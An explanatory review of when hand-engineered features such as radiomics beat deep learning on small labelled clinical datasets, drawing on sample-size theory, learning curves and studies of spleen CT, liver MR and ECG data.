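# Engineered features and deep learning on small labelled clinical datasets

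## Engineered features, learned features and the labels each needs

A clinical prediction model uses hospital data to estimate something about a patient, such as whether the spleen is torn or whether a cancer will return within five years. Machine learning builds these models from examples. Each example pairs a patient's data with a label, the answer the model should give, such as a diagnosis two radiologists agreed on, a biopsy result, or a record of death or survival. A scan or heart tracing holds too many raw values for a small model to use directly, so some procedure has to condense them into features, numbers that carry the information relevant to the answer.

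An engineered feature, also called hand-built or handcrafted, comes from a rule that people choose in advance. A learned feature comes from a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable weights, often millions of them, that are set during training. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers.

The choice between engineered and learned features matters most when labels are few. Many clinical studies have labels for a hundred or a few hundred patients, while the best-known early successes of deep learning in medical imaging each used more than 100,000 labelled images. A common argument is that engineered features can compensate for the shortage of labels because they encode medical knowledge.

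### Two pipelines for one problem

Wang, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Spleen Injury Detection Using 3D Active Contours and Machine Learning*, tried both approaches to telling torn spleens from healthy ones on the CT scans of 99 trauma patients. In their engineered pipeline, software outlines the spleen on every slice of the scan. Formulas then turn the outlined region into numbers that describe its brightness, texture and shape. A small classifier, the classification head, learns from the labelled patients how to combine those numbers into a prediction. Their best classifier was a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees.

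Radiomics is the practice of computing a large standard set of such features from an outlined region. Neha and Shukla (2026), in *Radiomics in Medical Imaging*, sort the features into brightness statistics, shape measures, texture measures, and versions of these computed after filtering the image. Texture contrast, for instance, is the average squared difference in grey level between neighbouring pixels. It is 0 for a uniform patch and 1 for a checkerboard of two adjacent grey levels.

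End-to-end training replaces feature formulas with features learned from labelled data. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, describe the procedure for photographs of the retina. The network computes a disease grade from an image's pixels. The training program compares that grade with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times for every image. Layer by layer, the network combines nearby pixels into local features and local features into global ones, without any description of a haemorrhage. Its last layer is the classification head.

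End-to-end training needs more labels than the engineered pipeline because it uses them to learn the features as well as to train the classification head. The retinal network, for example, had 22 million weights. Wang and colleagues took an intermediate approach for their deep model. They used a network pre-trained on a larger dataset of everyday photographs to extract features from each slice, then trained a second network to combine those features across the scan.

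### One feature worked through

Circularity, one of the shape features in the spleen study, is 4π × area / perimeter². A circle of radius r has area πr² and perimeter 2πr, so its circularity is 1. A square of side s has circularity 4πs² / 16s² = π/4, or about 0.785. Size cancels out, so a large and a small spleen of the same shape get the same value.

Cutting a slit 1 cm wide and 5 cm deep into one side of a 10 cm square reduces the area only from 100 to 95 cm² but increases the perimeter from 40 to 50 cm, so circularity drops from about 0.79 to 0.48. A laceration of the spleen has much the same effect because it often runs inward from the surface and breaks the smooth contour, which is what a radiologist looks for. Circularity expresses that break as a number, and calculating it requires no labels.

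Wang and colleagues found that their classifier's errors depended on the outline of the spleen. The classifier tended to miss mild tears when the outline was smooth and to raise false alarms on healthy spleens when image noise made the outline jagged.

### Training, testing and overfitting

Overfitting occurs when a model fits chance patterns in its training cases instead of patterns that hold for new patients. This can easily happen when there are few patients and many features. Suppose ten patients each have 1,000 yes-or-no features set by coin flips. Each feature has a 2 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten diagnoses, either directly or in reverse, so about two of the 1,000 will look like perfect tests for the disease. In *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm*, Riley, Whittle and colleagues (2026) use "optimism" to mean the gap between a model's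 performance on its training data and its performance in its target population.

Researchers therefore fit the model on a training set and score it on a test set of patients they held back. With few patients, they often add cross-validation. Wang and colleagues divided their training set into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been scored once. Every choice that uses the labels has to use only the training set. Neha and Shukla warn that selecting features on the full dataset before splitting it leaks information about the test patients and inflates the result, especially in small cohorts.

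The usual performance measure is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two torn spleens scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The torn spleen has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In the spleen study, the random forest reached an AUC of 0.91 and the deep model 0.72. Outlining failed for six patients, and the test set was a fifth of the remaining 93, or about 19 patients. If nine of them had torn spleens and ten did not, moving one torn spleen from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 0.11, so two patients could account for the whole difference between the models.

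### Why clinical labels are scarce

Expert time is the most visible cost. For the retinal study, 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded each image between three and seven times, for pay, and the average grader supplied 9,774 grades, which makes roughly 528,000 in all. Repetition has a purpose, because experts disagree. On one of the two test sets, all eight graders agreed on only 19.6% of the images that the majority judged to need referral. (Extra grades turned out to matter for the data used to measure performance. On the training images they brought no gain.)

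The rarer a condition is, the more images a team has to grade to find enough positive examples. In that same test set, which reflected ordinary screening, 7.8% of the gradable images showed diabetic eye disease that called for referral. At that rate, a team has to grade nearly 13,000 images to find 1,000 positive ones, even though diabetic eye disease is common by medical standards.

Some labels are not available when the data are collected. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate whether a condition is present now, from prognostic models, which estimate whether an outcome will follow within a set period. Researchers studying five-year recurrence must either wait five years for their labels or use old scans from old machines. Privacy further limits the supply, since hospitals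 restrict the transfer of sensitive data (Rundo and Militello, 2024, *Image biomarkers and explainable AI*). Smaller institutions also often have too few patients and lack the staff to annotate their records (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019, *Deep learning and alternative learning strategies for retrospective real-world clinical data*).

Counting images makes a small clinical dataset look large. Each of the 99 scans in the spleen study had between 42 and 122 slices, so the dataset held somewhere between 4,000 and 12,000 images. But all the slices of one scan show the same spleen, so each extra slice adds little information about how injuries vary from person to person.

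The number of patients can overstate how much data a study has. For a yes-or-no outcome, the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* takes the effective sample size to be the size of the smaller outcome group, so a cohort of 1,000 patients with 30 deaths has an effective size of 30. A model has to learn what distinguishes patients who died from those who survived, and 970 survivors cannot make up for having so few deaths.

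By that measure most clinical datasets are small. *Poor handling of continuous predictors in clinical prediction models using logistic regression*, a review of 118 models, found a median of 573 patients but only 100 outcome events, or about four events for each quantity the model had to estimate. The traditional advice is ten, but that rule is crude. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* gives an example with 19 such quantities in which a tailored calculation requires 488 participants and 91 events, just under five events per quantity. These figures apply to regression. Collins and colleagues point out that most other machine learning methods have no established sample size formula and typically need more data.

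Imaging cohorts are smaller still. *Are deep models in radiomics performing better than generic models?* (Demircioğlu, 2023) covers 69 studies that compared deep learning with standard radiomics. The median training set size was 196 in studies that held out an internal test group and 133 in those that used cross-validation.

### The datasets behind the early successes

Gulshan and colleagues wrote one of the two papers that set the expectation that deep learning in medicine needs much larger datasets. They developed their retinal network on 128,175 images, of which 33,246 showed disease that called for referral. The 89.3% of images with patient codes came from 69,573 people. The network reached AUCs of 0.991 and 0.990 on two separate test sets.

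Two months later Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017), in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, trained a network on skin photographs from a collection of 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases. (The training and test portions they list add up to 129,405, so two digits were probably swapped in one of the figures.) The network matched at least 21 dermatologists at separating malignant from benign lesions. Earlier work on skin lesions had typically used fewer than 1,000 images and had relied on outlining the lesion and computing features from it, but Esteva and colleagues did neither of these steps. They also took care not to split photographs of the same lesion, or of similar lesions on the same person, between the training and validation data.

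Both networks started with weights already trained to classify everyday photographs, about 1.28 million of them in the skin study. The well-known totals therefore understate how many images the networks were trained on, and they give little indication of the minimum number of medical labels a pre-trained network needs.

### The argument in four premises

The case for engineered features on small datasets has four parts:

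1. Deep networks need many labels.
2. Clinical tasks lack them.
3. People can write medical knowledge into features.
4. Such features can therefore replace the missing labels.

According to the review *Radiomics, deep learning and early diagnosis in oncology*, radiomics is feasible in studies with hundreds of patients, but deep learning needs at least thousands of training samples. Wang and colleagues concluded from their spleen result that hand-crafted features "can overcome sample size limitations". *Toward Multi-Modal Deep Learning for Pulmonary Disease Classification* (July 2026) reported a model for 668 chest X-rays from 408 patients. The researchers used only texture and gradient features because they expected a deep network to overfit, and their model reached an AUC of 0.755. They did not train a deep network, so the study did not test this expectation.

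Evidence on whether deep networks need many labels comes from learning theory and from experiments that retrain the same model on more and more cases. Gulshan and colleagues trained a model on random subsets of 208 to 103,698 images and found that performance levelled off at around 60,000, of which some 17,000 called for referral. They recommended "tens of thousands of abnormal cases" for similar projects, which is more than their curve implies. They did not fit a model with engineered features to the same subsets, so the experiment cannot give the crossover size, the number of training cases at which deep learning catches up with engineered features. Tests of pre-trained models are also relevant, since reused weights may reduce the number of labels needed.

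Surveys of cohort size largely establish that labels were scarce in the period they cover. The shortage may ease for some tasks. *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025) uses a language model to extract training labels for arm X-rays. This could spare experts much of the labelling work when the answer is already written down, but no such method can supply labels for outcomes that have not happened yet.

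Formulas for engineered features vary in how much medical knowledge they contain. Circularity captures a sign that radiologists already use for torn spleens. Most radiomics features contain little knowledge of any particular disease, because the same texture formulas are used for lung tumours and livers alike. *When LLMs Analyze Scars* (2026) tests the value of medical knowledge more directly. A language model helped design features for photographs of scars, and removing the medical context from its instructions lowered performance. The method still performed fairly well with as few as two training images per class. Leaving out the shape features lowered one score from 0.73 to 0.64, but this is weak evidence because the spread around each figure was almost 0.2. The useful signs may also be ones nobody has described. Gulshan and colleagues raised this possibility about their own network, and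 studies of what networks learn can help to determine whether it is true.

Only a direct comparison, on the same patients and with a competent version of each model, can show whether features replace labels. They can never replace all of them, because the classification head still needs labelled patients. Rundo and Militello cite a rule of thumb of ten patients per feature, under which a standard set of 1,000 radiomics features would need 10,000 patients. In practice researchers reduce the set first, but choosing which features to keep usually requires labels too. Producing the outline can also require training data. The software that traced the spleens for Wang and colleagues came from an earlier project with 108 training patients, more than the total number in the injury study.

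## What learning theory predicts about small training sets

The case for engineered features rests on the assumption that models using them need fewer labels than a deep network and lose little accuracy. In learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from examples, the saving in labels and the loss of accuracy are separate quantities, and which approach performs better depends on the size of both.

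### Three parts of prediction error

Suppose 100 patients have scans that look exactly alike, and ten of them have a tear that the scan does not show. The best available rule is to call all 100 healthy, which is wrong ten times. This 10% is the irreducible error, or Bayes risk. Training on more patients cannot lower it, but adding a blood test might, because it would give the model new information.

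Any real model does somewhat worse than the best possible rule, and the difference is its excess error. The usual way to divide the excess starts from the model's class, meaning every model that the training procedure could have produced, such as all logistic regressions on five given features. With R for the error rate on new patients, *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) writes the split as:

R(trained model) − R(best possible rule) = [R(trained model) − R(best in class)] + [R(best in class) − R(best possible rule)]

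The first bracket is the estimation error and the second is the approximation error. Suppose the best possible rule is wrong for 10% of patients, the best five-feature regression for 16%, and the five-feature regression fitted to 100 patients for 21%. The approximation error is 6 percentage points and would remain even with a million patients. The estimation error is 5 points and shrinks as the training set grows.

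A larger class of models usually has less approximation error and more estimation error. This resembles the trade-off between bias and variance, although *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that the two pairs are not exactly the same. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) add optimisation error, which arises when the training algorithm stops short of the best fit to the training data. Comparing only finished models does not separate this error from the other two, so a badly tuned network can be mistaken for one that lacks data.

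### What a fixed feature set gains and loses

A feature-based classifier computes features from the raw image and then combines them, so it is also a function of the raw image. Feature-based classifiers are therefore a subset of all image classifiers, and the best of them cannot outperform the best image classifier overall. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) states that, similarly, a restricted class never fits the training data better than the full class.

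The restriction does harm only if the features discard information that matters, as circularity can. The 10 cm square with a slit in the previous section had a circularity of 0.48, the same as an intact rectangle about 4.35 times as long as it is wide. A classifier that receives only circularity has to give both shapes the same score, however many patients it trains on. Adding the ratio of length to width would separate the two.

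Using fewer coefficients reduces estimation error. In linear regression with p coefficients, this error is about pσ²/n when patients far outnumber features, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome and n is the number of patients. A model with ten times as many coefficients therefore needs ten times as many patients for the same error. Logistic regression behaves similarly. The variance of its estimated coefficients falls in proportion to 1/n, and Riley and colleagues base a fast approximation on this.

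For flexible models the number of inputs can matter far more. Jiao and colleagues show that the squared error in learning a smooth function of d inputs shrinks like n to the power −2β/(2β + d), where n is the number of cases and β measures how smooth the function is. When β = 2, halving the error takes 2.8 times as many cases with two inputs, 11 times as many with ten, and 67 million times as many with 100. A scan has far more than 100 pixels, so a network that could exploit only smoothness could not learn from images in practice. Networks do learn from images, so images and diagnoses must have more structure than this rate assumes. Condensing a scan into ten features is one way to exploit that structure.

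### An illustrative crossover

In a simple model, the excess error with n training examples is A + D/n, where A is the approximation error and D/n is the estimation error. As a made-up example, suppose the excess error is 0.06 + 5/n for engineered features and 0.02 + 45/n for a network trained end to end.

| Training patients | Engineered features | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.470 |
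| 250 | 0.080 | 0.200 |
| 500 | 0.070 | 0.110 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 4,000 | 0.061 | 0.031 |

The curves meet at n = 1,000. Setting the two expressions equal gives the general rule:

crossover size = (D of network − D of features) / (A of features − A of network)

Here that is 40 / 0.04. Changing one quantity at a time moves the result a long way.

| Change | Calculation | Crossover size |
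|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 0.04 | 1,000 |
| Pre-training cuts the network's D from 45 to 15 | 10 / 0.04 | 250 |
| Better features cut their A from 0.06 to 0.03 | 40 / 0.01 | 4,000 |
| Poor features have an A of 0.30 | 40 / 0.28 | about 143 |

With the poor features, both models have a high excess error, about 0.335, where the curves meet. A small crossover size therefore doesn't show that a network trained on so few patients is useful.

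With the better features, a small change in approximation error can greatly change the crossover size. Their approximation error is 0.03, only 0.01 above the network's, and lowering it to 0.025 doubles the crossover size to 8,000. At 0.02, the engineered features outperform the network at every training set size.

Crossings are also hard to detect, because the models differ so little near them. In the original example the gap is 0.01 at 800 patients and 0.008 at 1,250. An error rate of 10% measured on 100 test patients has a standard error of 0.03, which is at least three times either gap.

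Riley and colleagues ran a simulation that partly checks whether the D/n shape is realistic. They used synthetic records of women with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, and set the true risk formula. A model using this exact formula had an AUC of 0.76. They trained several kinds of model on the same nine predictors, with 1,000 random training sets at each size.

| Method | Mean AUC, 75 women | Mean AUC, 456 women |
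|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Random forest, shallow trees | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Random forest, deep trees | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Boosted deep trees | 0.64 | 0.67 |

When the training set grew sixfold, the shortfall of logistic regression dropped from 0.08 to 0.01, which is about what D/n predicts. The shortfall of boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, fell only from 0.12 to 0.09, so the D/n pattern does not hold for every model. The setup also favoured logistic regression, which had no approximation error because the true formula was itself a logistic regression.

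At the smaller size, performance depends a lot on luck, which the averages don't show. The lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, had a mean AUC of 0.65 with 75 women, but 95% of the runs fell between 0.50 and 0.73. Two teams using the same method on the same kind of patients could therefore get models that range from no better than chance to fairly good.

### Knowledge in features and in architectures

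Training data rarely determine a single model, because many functions can fit the same hundred patients equally well. Which one a learning method selects depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to favour some functions over others. Choosing features and designing a network are two ways to supply this bias.

Invariance is the clearest case. A quantity is invariant to a change if the change does not alter it. Circularity is invariant to size, position and rotation, so a classifier that uses it does not need training examples to learn that a torn spleen is still torn when it lies 2 cm further left.

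Convolutional networks, the type used for the retinal and skin results, slide the same small filter over the whole image. A 3 × 3 filter uses the same nine weights at every position, whereas a layer with a separate weight for every pair of input and output pixels would need 100 million for a 100 × 100 image. A filter that learns to detect a bright edge in one corner therefore detects it everywhere, so the training set need not include an example at each position. Engineers built this general knowledge about images into the network before training.

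Researchers can also teach a model an invariance by adding rotated, shifted or flipped copies of each training image. In *Tackling the small data problem in medical image classification with artificial intelligence* (2024), Piffer, Ubaldi and colleagues found that 69% of 77 studies on small image datasets used such basic augmentation and 75% reused a pre-trained network. Pre-training also supplies an inductive bias, which comes from other data. In *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025), Demircioğlu explains that pre-training can work across domains because the early layers of a network trained on photographs resemble general-purpose edge and texture filters, so training on the medical data can concentrate on the later layers.

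An invariance that does not hold for the task raises approximation error. Circularity does not depend on size, which does not matter for finding tears but means it cannot detect an enlarged spleen. Flipping chest X-rays from left to right trains a network to ignore which side the heart is on, which is the diagnostic finding in the few patients with dextrocardia.

Engineered features still supply knowledge about the organ that standard architectures lack. Convolution assumes that nearby pixels are related, but it includes nothing specific to spleens. An outline of the spleen gives the model the relevant region, and circularity gives it a relevant property of the shape. A network has to learn both from labels or earlier training. However, most radiomics features describe local texture, as Demircioğlu points out, while a network can also combine information from distant parts of the image.

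### Why the number of weights is a poor guide

A network with far more weights than training images can still perform well on new patients. A common argument for engineered features, based only on the number of weights, is that a network with millions of them must memorise a few hundred patients. Piffer and colleagues write that deep learning generally needs more than a million samples to train without overfitting. The retinal network of Gulshan and colleagues is a counterexample. It had 22 million weights, about 172 for every training image, yet reached an AUC of 0.99 on new patients. A rule of ten cases per weight would have required 220 million images. Pre-training on photographs makes up some of that shortfall, but far from all of it.

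One theoretical explanation is double descent. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as the classical account of overfitting predicts. The error peaks around the size at which the model can just fit every training label, and can fall again beyond that size.

The effect is easy to calculate for linear regression. Suppose the training set has 100 patients and p independent, normally distributed features. If several sets of coefficients fit the training data equally well, the regression uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. The expected error due to label noise is then σ² × p / (99 − p) for fewer than 99 features and σ² × 100 / (p − 101) for more than 101.

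| Features | Error due to label noise, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With about as many features as patients, there is essentially one way to fit all the labels, including their noise, and it often requires very large coefficients that cancel each other out for the training patients but not for new ones. With 1,000 features, there are infinitely many ways to fit the labels, and some use only very small coefficients. The size of the coefficients matters here, and their number is a poor proxy for it. Jiao and colleagues review guarantees for neural networks that rely on the same principle. These guarantees limit the size of the weights and hold for networks of any width, including those with more weights than training cases.

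If the true signal is spread evenly over 1,000 features, a model fitted to 100 patients recovers only about a tenth of it. The model avoids wild predictions mostly by keeping its predictions close to the average, so the last row of the table does not mean that 1,000 features work as well as ten.

Benign overfitting is the more favourable case, in which a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts almost as well as the best model in its class. The mathematical results for linear regression require the signal to lie in a few directions along which patients differ strongly, alongside a very large number of other directions along which they differ only slightly. These weak directions absorb the noise in small portions that largely cancel out for new patients. In effect, they act as a penalty on large coefficients for the strong directions.

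Whether a clinical dataset has that structure must be tested empirically. A faint sign in a noisy scan may well lie in one of the weak directions, where the model would treat it as noise. The guarantees for networks also have conditions. Those based on weight size assume that training finds the best possible fit, and the analyses in Jiao and colleagues' review that also cover the training algorithm apply to specially structured networks. These results refute the claim that a large network must overfit a small dataset, but they don't establish how well such a network will do with 200 patients.

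### More features than patients

The peak in the table also matters for engineered features, because radiomics datasets often have about as many features as patients, or more. *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics* (Demircioğlu, 2026) lists 32 public datasets with more than 100 patients each. In 27 of them the features outnumber the patients, and the median is about four features per patient. One brain tumour dataset has 11,165 features for 187 patients. Another dataset has 108 features for 114 patients, which is almost exactly where ordinary regression performs worst.

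Chance matches like those in the earlier coin-flip example also occur in cohorts of ordinary size. Suppose a team computes 1,000 features, none of which is related to treatment response, for 50 patients who respond and 50 who do not. Each feature's AUC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058. If the features are independent, the most extreme AUC in these patients will typically be about 0.70 or, in the opposite direction, 0.30. Real radiomics features overlap heavily, which reduces the effective number of attempts, but chance matches still occur.

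Selecting a few features first does not remove the problem, because the selection step still has to find the real signals among hundreds of candidates. Demircioğlu notes in a 2025 review that leaving out a few patients can change which features look relevant. *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection* (Demircioğlu, 2021) found, in tests on ten datasets, that selecting features before splitting the data, the leak described in the previous section, inflated AUC by up to 0.15.

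*Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?* describes an extreme example, a study of liver fibrosis that tried 24 texture filter levels on 53 patients, only 16 of whom had no fibrosis. Another study tested 69 hypotheses on 11 patients with breast cancer. By the old rule of ten events per predictor, the fibrosis data could support one or two predictors, and the breast cancer data could not support any.

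The term "engineered features" therefore covers two very different statistical situations. A single shape measure that a radiologist picked in advance has a small D. Searching for the best of a thousand standard texture measures may give a D as large as a pre-trained network's, and those measures are based on little knowledge of the disease that could make up for it.

### The Riley criteria

*Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2020) replaced the ten-events rule for deciding how many patients a regression model needs. For a yes-or-no outcome, its procedure calculates the sample size required to meet each of four targets, and the study must use the largest of the four.

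The target that usually decides the matter concerns shrinkage. An overfitted model makes predictions that are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Multiplying its coefficients by a shrinkage factor S below 1 pulls them back. Riley and colleagues aim for S of at least 0.9, so that the predictor effects need to shrink by no more than 10%. Pate, Riley and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, give the formula:

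n = Q / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² / S)]

Q is the number of candidate coefficients. R² is the Cox-Snell R², which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model is likely to explain. Its maximum is below 1 for a yes-or-no outcome.

For a model with 20 candidate coefficients, an expected R² of 0.1 and S set to 0.9, the required sample size is 20 / [(S − 1) ln(1 − R²/S)] = 20 / 0.01178 ≈ 1,698 patients. If the outcome occurs in 30% of patients, about 509 of them have it. The other targets require fewer patients in this example.

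| Target | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Overall risk known to within 0.05 | 323 |
| Average error in predicted risk of at most 0.05 | about 880 |
| Shrinkage factor of at least 0.9 | 1,698 |
| Optimism in model fit of at most 0.05 | about 525 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the strength of the signal. If the expected R² were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the shrinkage target would require 494 patients. By the same formula, a cohort of 150 can support one candidate coefficient at an R² of 0.1 and six at an R² of 0.3. A thousand candidates at an R² of 0.1 would require about 85,000 patients. That last figure does not describe real radiomics practice, because no sensible team would fit 1,000 coefficients without a penalty or a selection step. But Riley and colleagues warn that penalties do not reliably prevent overfitting, because their strength has to be estimated from the same small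 dataset, and that estimate is least reliable when overfitting is worst.

They also insist that Q should count every predictor a team considered, including the ones it later dropped. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked and underpowered*, applied the criteria to 116 radiomics studies from 2023 but counted only the features in the final model, a median of 14, on the grounds that using all the extracted features would make no sense. Even so, only 12 of the 116 training sets were large enough, and the median set had 150 patients. Since searching through hundreds of features causes overfitting, 12 is probably an overestimate. Inadequate samples are less common among prediction models in general, but *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* still found that 69 of 94 had samples that were too small.

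In their 2020 guidance, Riley and colleagues also cite simulations in which machine learning methods needed more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, and some remained unstable with over 200 events per predictor. Those simulations started from a given list of predictors, so they do not cover a pre-trained network that turns an image into features.

### Where the crossover should move

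Researchers can test the crossover formula's predictions by training both kinds of model on growing subsets of the same patients. Pre-training should let the network overtake engineered features with a smaller training set, especially when the pre-training data resemble the clinical task. The network should need a larger training set to overtake features that capture a known sign of the disease. If nobody has described the useful signs, engineered features have a high approximation error, and the network should overtake them with a small training set.

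The number of candidate features should also affect the crossing. In the illustrative model, if a long list of texture measures raises the engineered model's D from 5 to 25 without improving its A, the crossing drops from 1,000 to 500. Noisier labels should raise the crossing. In linear regression D is proportional to the noise variance, and if doubling that variance doubles D for both models, the crossing moves from 1,000 to 2,000.

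With unlimited data, a fused model can in principle do at least as well as either of its parts, because its classification head can give zero weight to unneeded features. But it has more parameters to estimate, which is harder with few patients, so it should help most when each set of features contains information the other lacks.

The curves may also cross more than once. An unpenalised regression on 100 features can get worse as the training set approaches 100 patients, so a network could overtake it at that point and fall behind again as the set grows further. A comparison at one sample size would not show these crossings.

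A general threshold, such as using deep learning only above 1,000 patients, would require all four quantities in the formula to be the same for every task, but they depend on the disease, the features, the network, its pre-training and the quality of the labels. Even the Riley criteria, which cover only regression, give no constant ratio of events to candidate coefficients. In their worked examples, the ratio ranges from 8.75 for pre-eclampsia to 23.1 for recurrent blood clots.

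The sample size needed also depends on the model's purpose. In the 2026 simulation by Riley and colleagues, one regression method on one task needed 456 women to reach an average error of 0.05 in predicted risk, and about 1,000 for a 90% chance of well-calibrated predictions. It needed only 75 to achieve 80% of the greatest possible net benefit, a measure that weighs correct treatment against unnecessary treatment. But 68% of the women had a bad outcome, and treating every woman without a model would have achieved 88%.

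## Experiments that vary the number of training cases

Researchers can measure a crossover size directly by training both kinds of model on 50 patients from one dataset, then on 100, 200 and so on, and scoring every model on the same held-out patients. Plotting performance against training-set size gives a learning curve for each kind of model. Comparing separate studies of different sizes cannot replace this experiment, because the studies also differ in disease, scanner, labels and features.

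### What a shrunken training set can show

*ConceptM³oE* (2026), which studies networks for microscope slides of tissue, is a clean example of this kind of experiment. The researchers trained each model on random subsets of 50, 100 and 150 cases and on the full pool of 164, keeping the validation and test cases fixed. They repeated this five times at each size, since a single small subset can give unusually good results by chance. However, the design understates how much results vary by chance at the larger sizes. Two random subsets of 150 cases from a pool of 164 share about 137 cases, so their results will agree more closely than results from two unrelated groups of 150 patients.

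When the validation set is fixed, the number of training cases also understates how many labels were used. Researchers use validation cases to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, so a model "trained on 50 patients" may have drawn on the labels of several hundred. A hospital with only 50 labelled patients could not do this. Some teams skip tuning at the smaller sizes and reuse the settings that worked best on the full dataset. Those settings may suit a small training set badly, which can make a model seem to need more data than it does.

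A small sample from a large dataset may also not behave like a small clinical study. Shrivastava (2026), in *Below what training size do deep tabular generators stop beating trivial baselines?*, tested this for a different task, generating synthetic patient records. Shrivastava ranked seven methods on eight large public tables, cut down to as few as 200 rows, and on four clinical datasets that were small to begin with. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.57 to 0.64 between the two groups. A τ of 0.6 means that about four of the 21 possible pairs of methods swap order. Simple methods led almost everywhere on the reduced tables, while deep models came first on two of the four small datasets and tied for first on a third.

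Part of that disagreement is probably noise. The smallest clinical datasets had about 60 test patients each, and in 81% of all comparisons the gap between the top two methods was smaller than the variation between random restarts of the same method. Still, the 200-patient point on a large dataset's learning curve is weaker evidence about a study of 200 patients than it appears to be.

### A liver-scan task with purpose-built features

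In *Comparison of handcrafted features and convolutional neural networks*, Lin, Hasenstab and colleagues (2020) varied the number of training cases for a narrow task, checking whether a liver MR scan is good enough to use. Patients receive a contrast agent that brightens healthy liver cells and leaves blood vessels and most lesions dark. If the scan is taken too early, or the liver works poorly, vessels and liver look alike and lesions are hard to find. Two radiologists classified 1,201 image series from 406 patients, 902 as adequate and 299 as suboptimal. The training set contained 826 series from 70% of the patients.

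The engineered-feature method used a random forest to combine only ten numbers per scan. Three came from a mixture model, which fits two bell curves to the brightness values inside the liver, ideally one for vessels and one for liver tissue. Three more summarised a topological measure, calculated at a series of brightness thresholds: the number of separate bright pieces, minus the number of tunnels through them, plus the number of enclosed holes. In a simplified example, a bright liver with 20 dark vessels running through it scores 1 − 20 = −19, and a liver whose vessels are as bright as the tissue scores 1. The last four numbers were standard texture measures.

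The network was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design. Lin and colleagues probably trained it from scratch, because they describe no pre-training and gave the network ten slices at once, whereas the usual pre-trained weights are for photographs with three colour channels. They passed 128 learned features from the network to a random forest as well, so that both sides had the same kind of classifier.

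With engineered features, AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.91 at every training size. The network did not converge when trained on 50 series, but its AUC was about 0.58 with 100 series and 0.88 with 400. On the full training set, AUC was 0.93 for the network and 0.91 for the engineered features, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.904–0.957 and 0.873–0.941. The curves probably meet at several hundred series, but the intervals overlap so much that the network may not have outperformed the engineered features at all. Each patient contributed about three series, so 400 series could come from as few as 140 patients.

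Performance depended heavily on the choice of features. On the full training set, the three mixture-model numbers alone gave an AUC of 0.88, because they measure almost exactly what a radiologist looks for, dark vessels against a bright liver. The texture measures alone gave 0.70. A model that used only texture would have started to do worse than the network somewhere between 100 and 400 training series.

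The network's results at the smallest sizes deserve less trust. A 50-layer network can normally memorise 50 images, so a failure to converge suggests that the training procedure was at least partly at fault. This is the optimisation error described in the previous section, and a pre-trained network might well have avoided it.

Combining the ten engineered and 128 learned features gave the best results across training sizes. With the full training set, AUC rose by only 0.01, to 0.94. Lin and colleagues set each model's threshold to detect 95% of the suboptimal scans, since missing one could end the examination too early. The engineered model then correctly passed 62% of the adequate scans, the network 69% and the fused model 72%. In the fused model, the engineered features ranked highest when training data were scarce and ranked lower as the training set grew.

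### Three tasks from one collection of heart tracings

*On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning* (Zvuloni, Read and colleagues, 2022) used about 2,000 times as much data. The dataset contained 2.3 million 12-lead ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity that last seven to ten seconds, from a telehealth network in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. The 557 engineered features mostly described the timing of the heartbeats and the shape of the waves in each lead. A random forest used these features, a network trained end to end used the raw tracing, and a fused model used both.

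| Task | Measure | Features, full set | Network, full set | Recordings at which the network caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing six rhythm and conduction disorders | Mean AUPRC | 0.92 | 0.91 | about 500,000 |
| Predicting atrial fibrillation within five years | AUC | 0.86 | 0.87 | about 700,000 |
| Estimating age | R² | 0.60 | 0.83 | ahead from 1,000, the smallest size |

AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of true cases found. R² is the share of the variation in age that the model explains.

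For diagnosis, the engineered features scored best with 100,000 training recordings, and the network needed 500,000 to reach a comparable score. But the two were close at every training set size, and the test set held only 11 to 35 recordings of each disorder, plus 12 with more than one disorder. Zvuloni and colleagues acknowledge that this limits any ranking of the methods.

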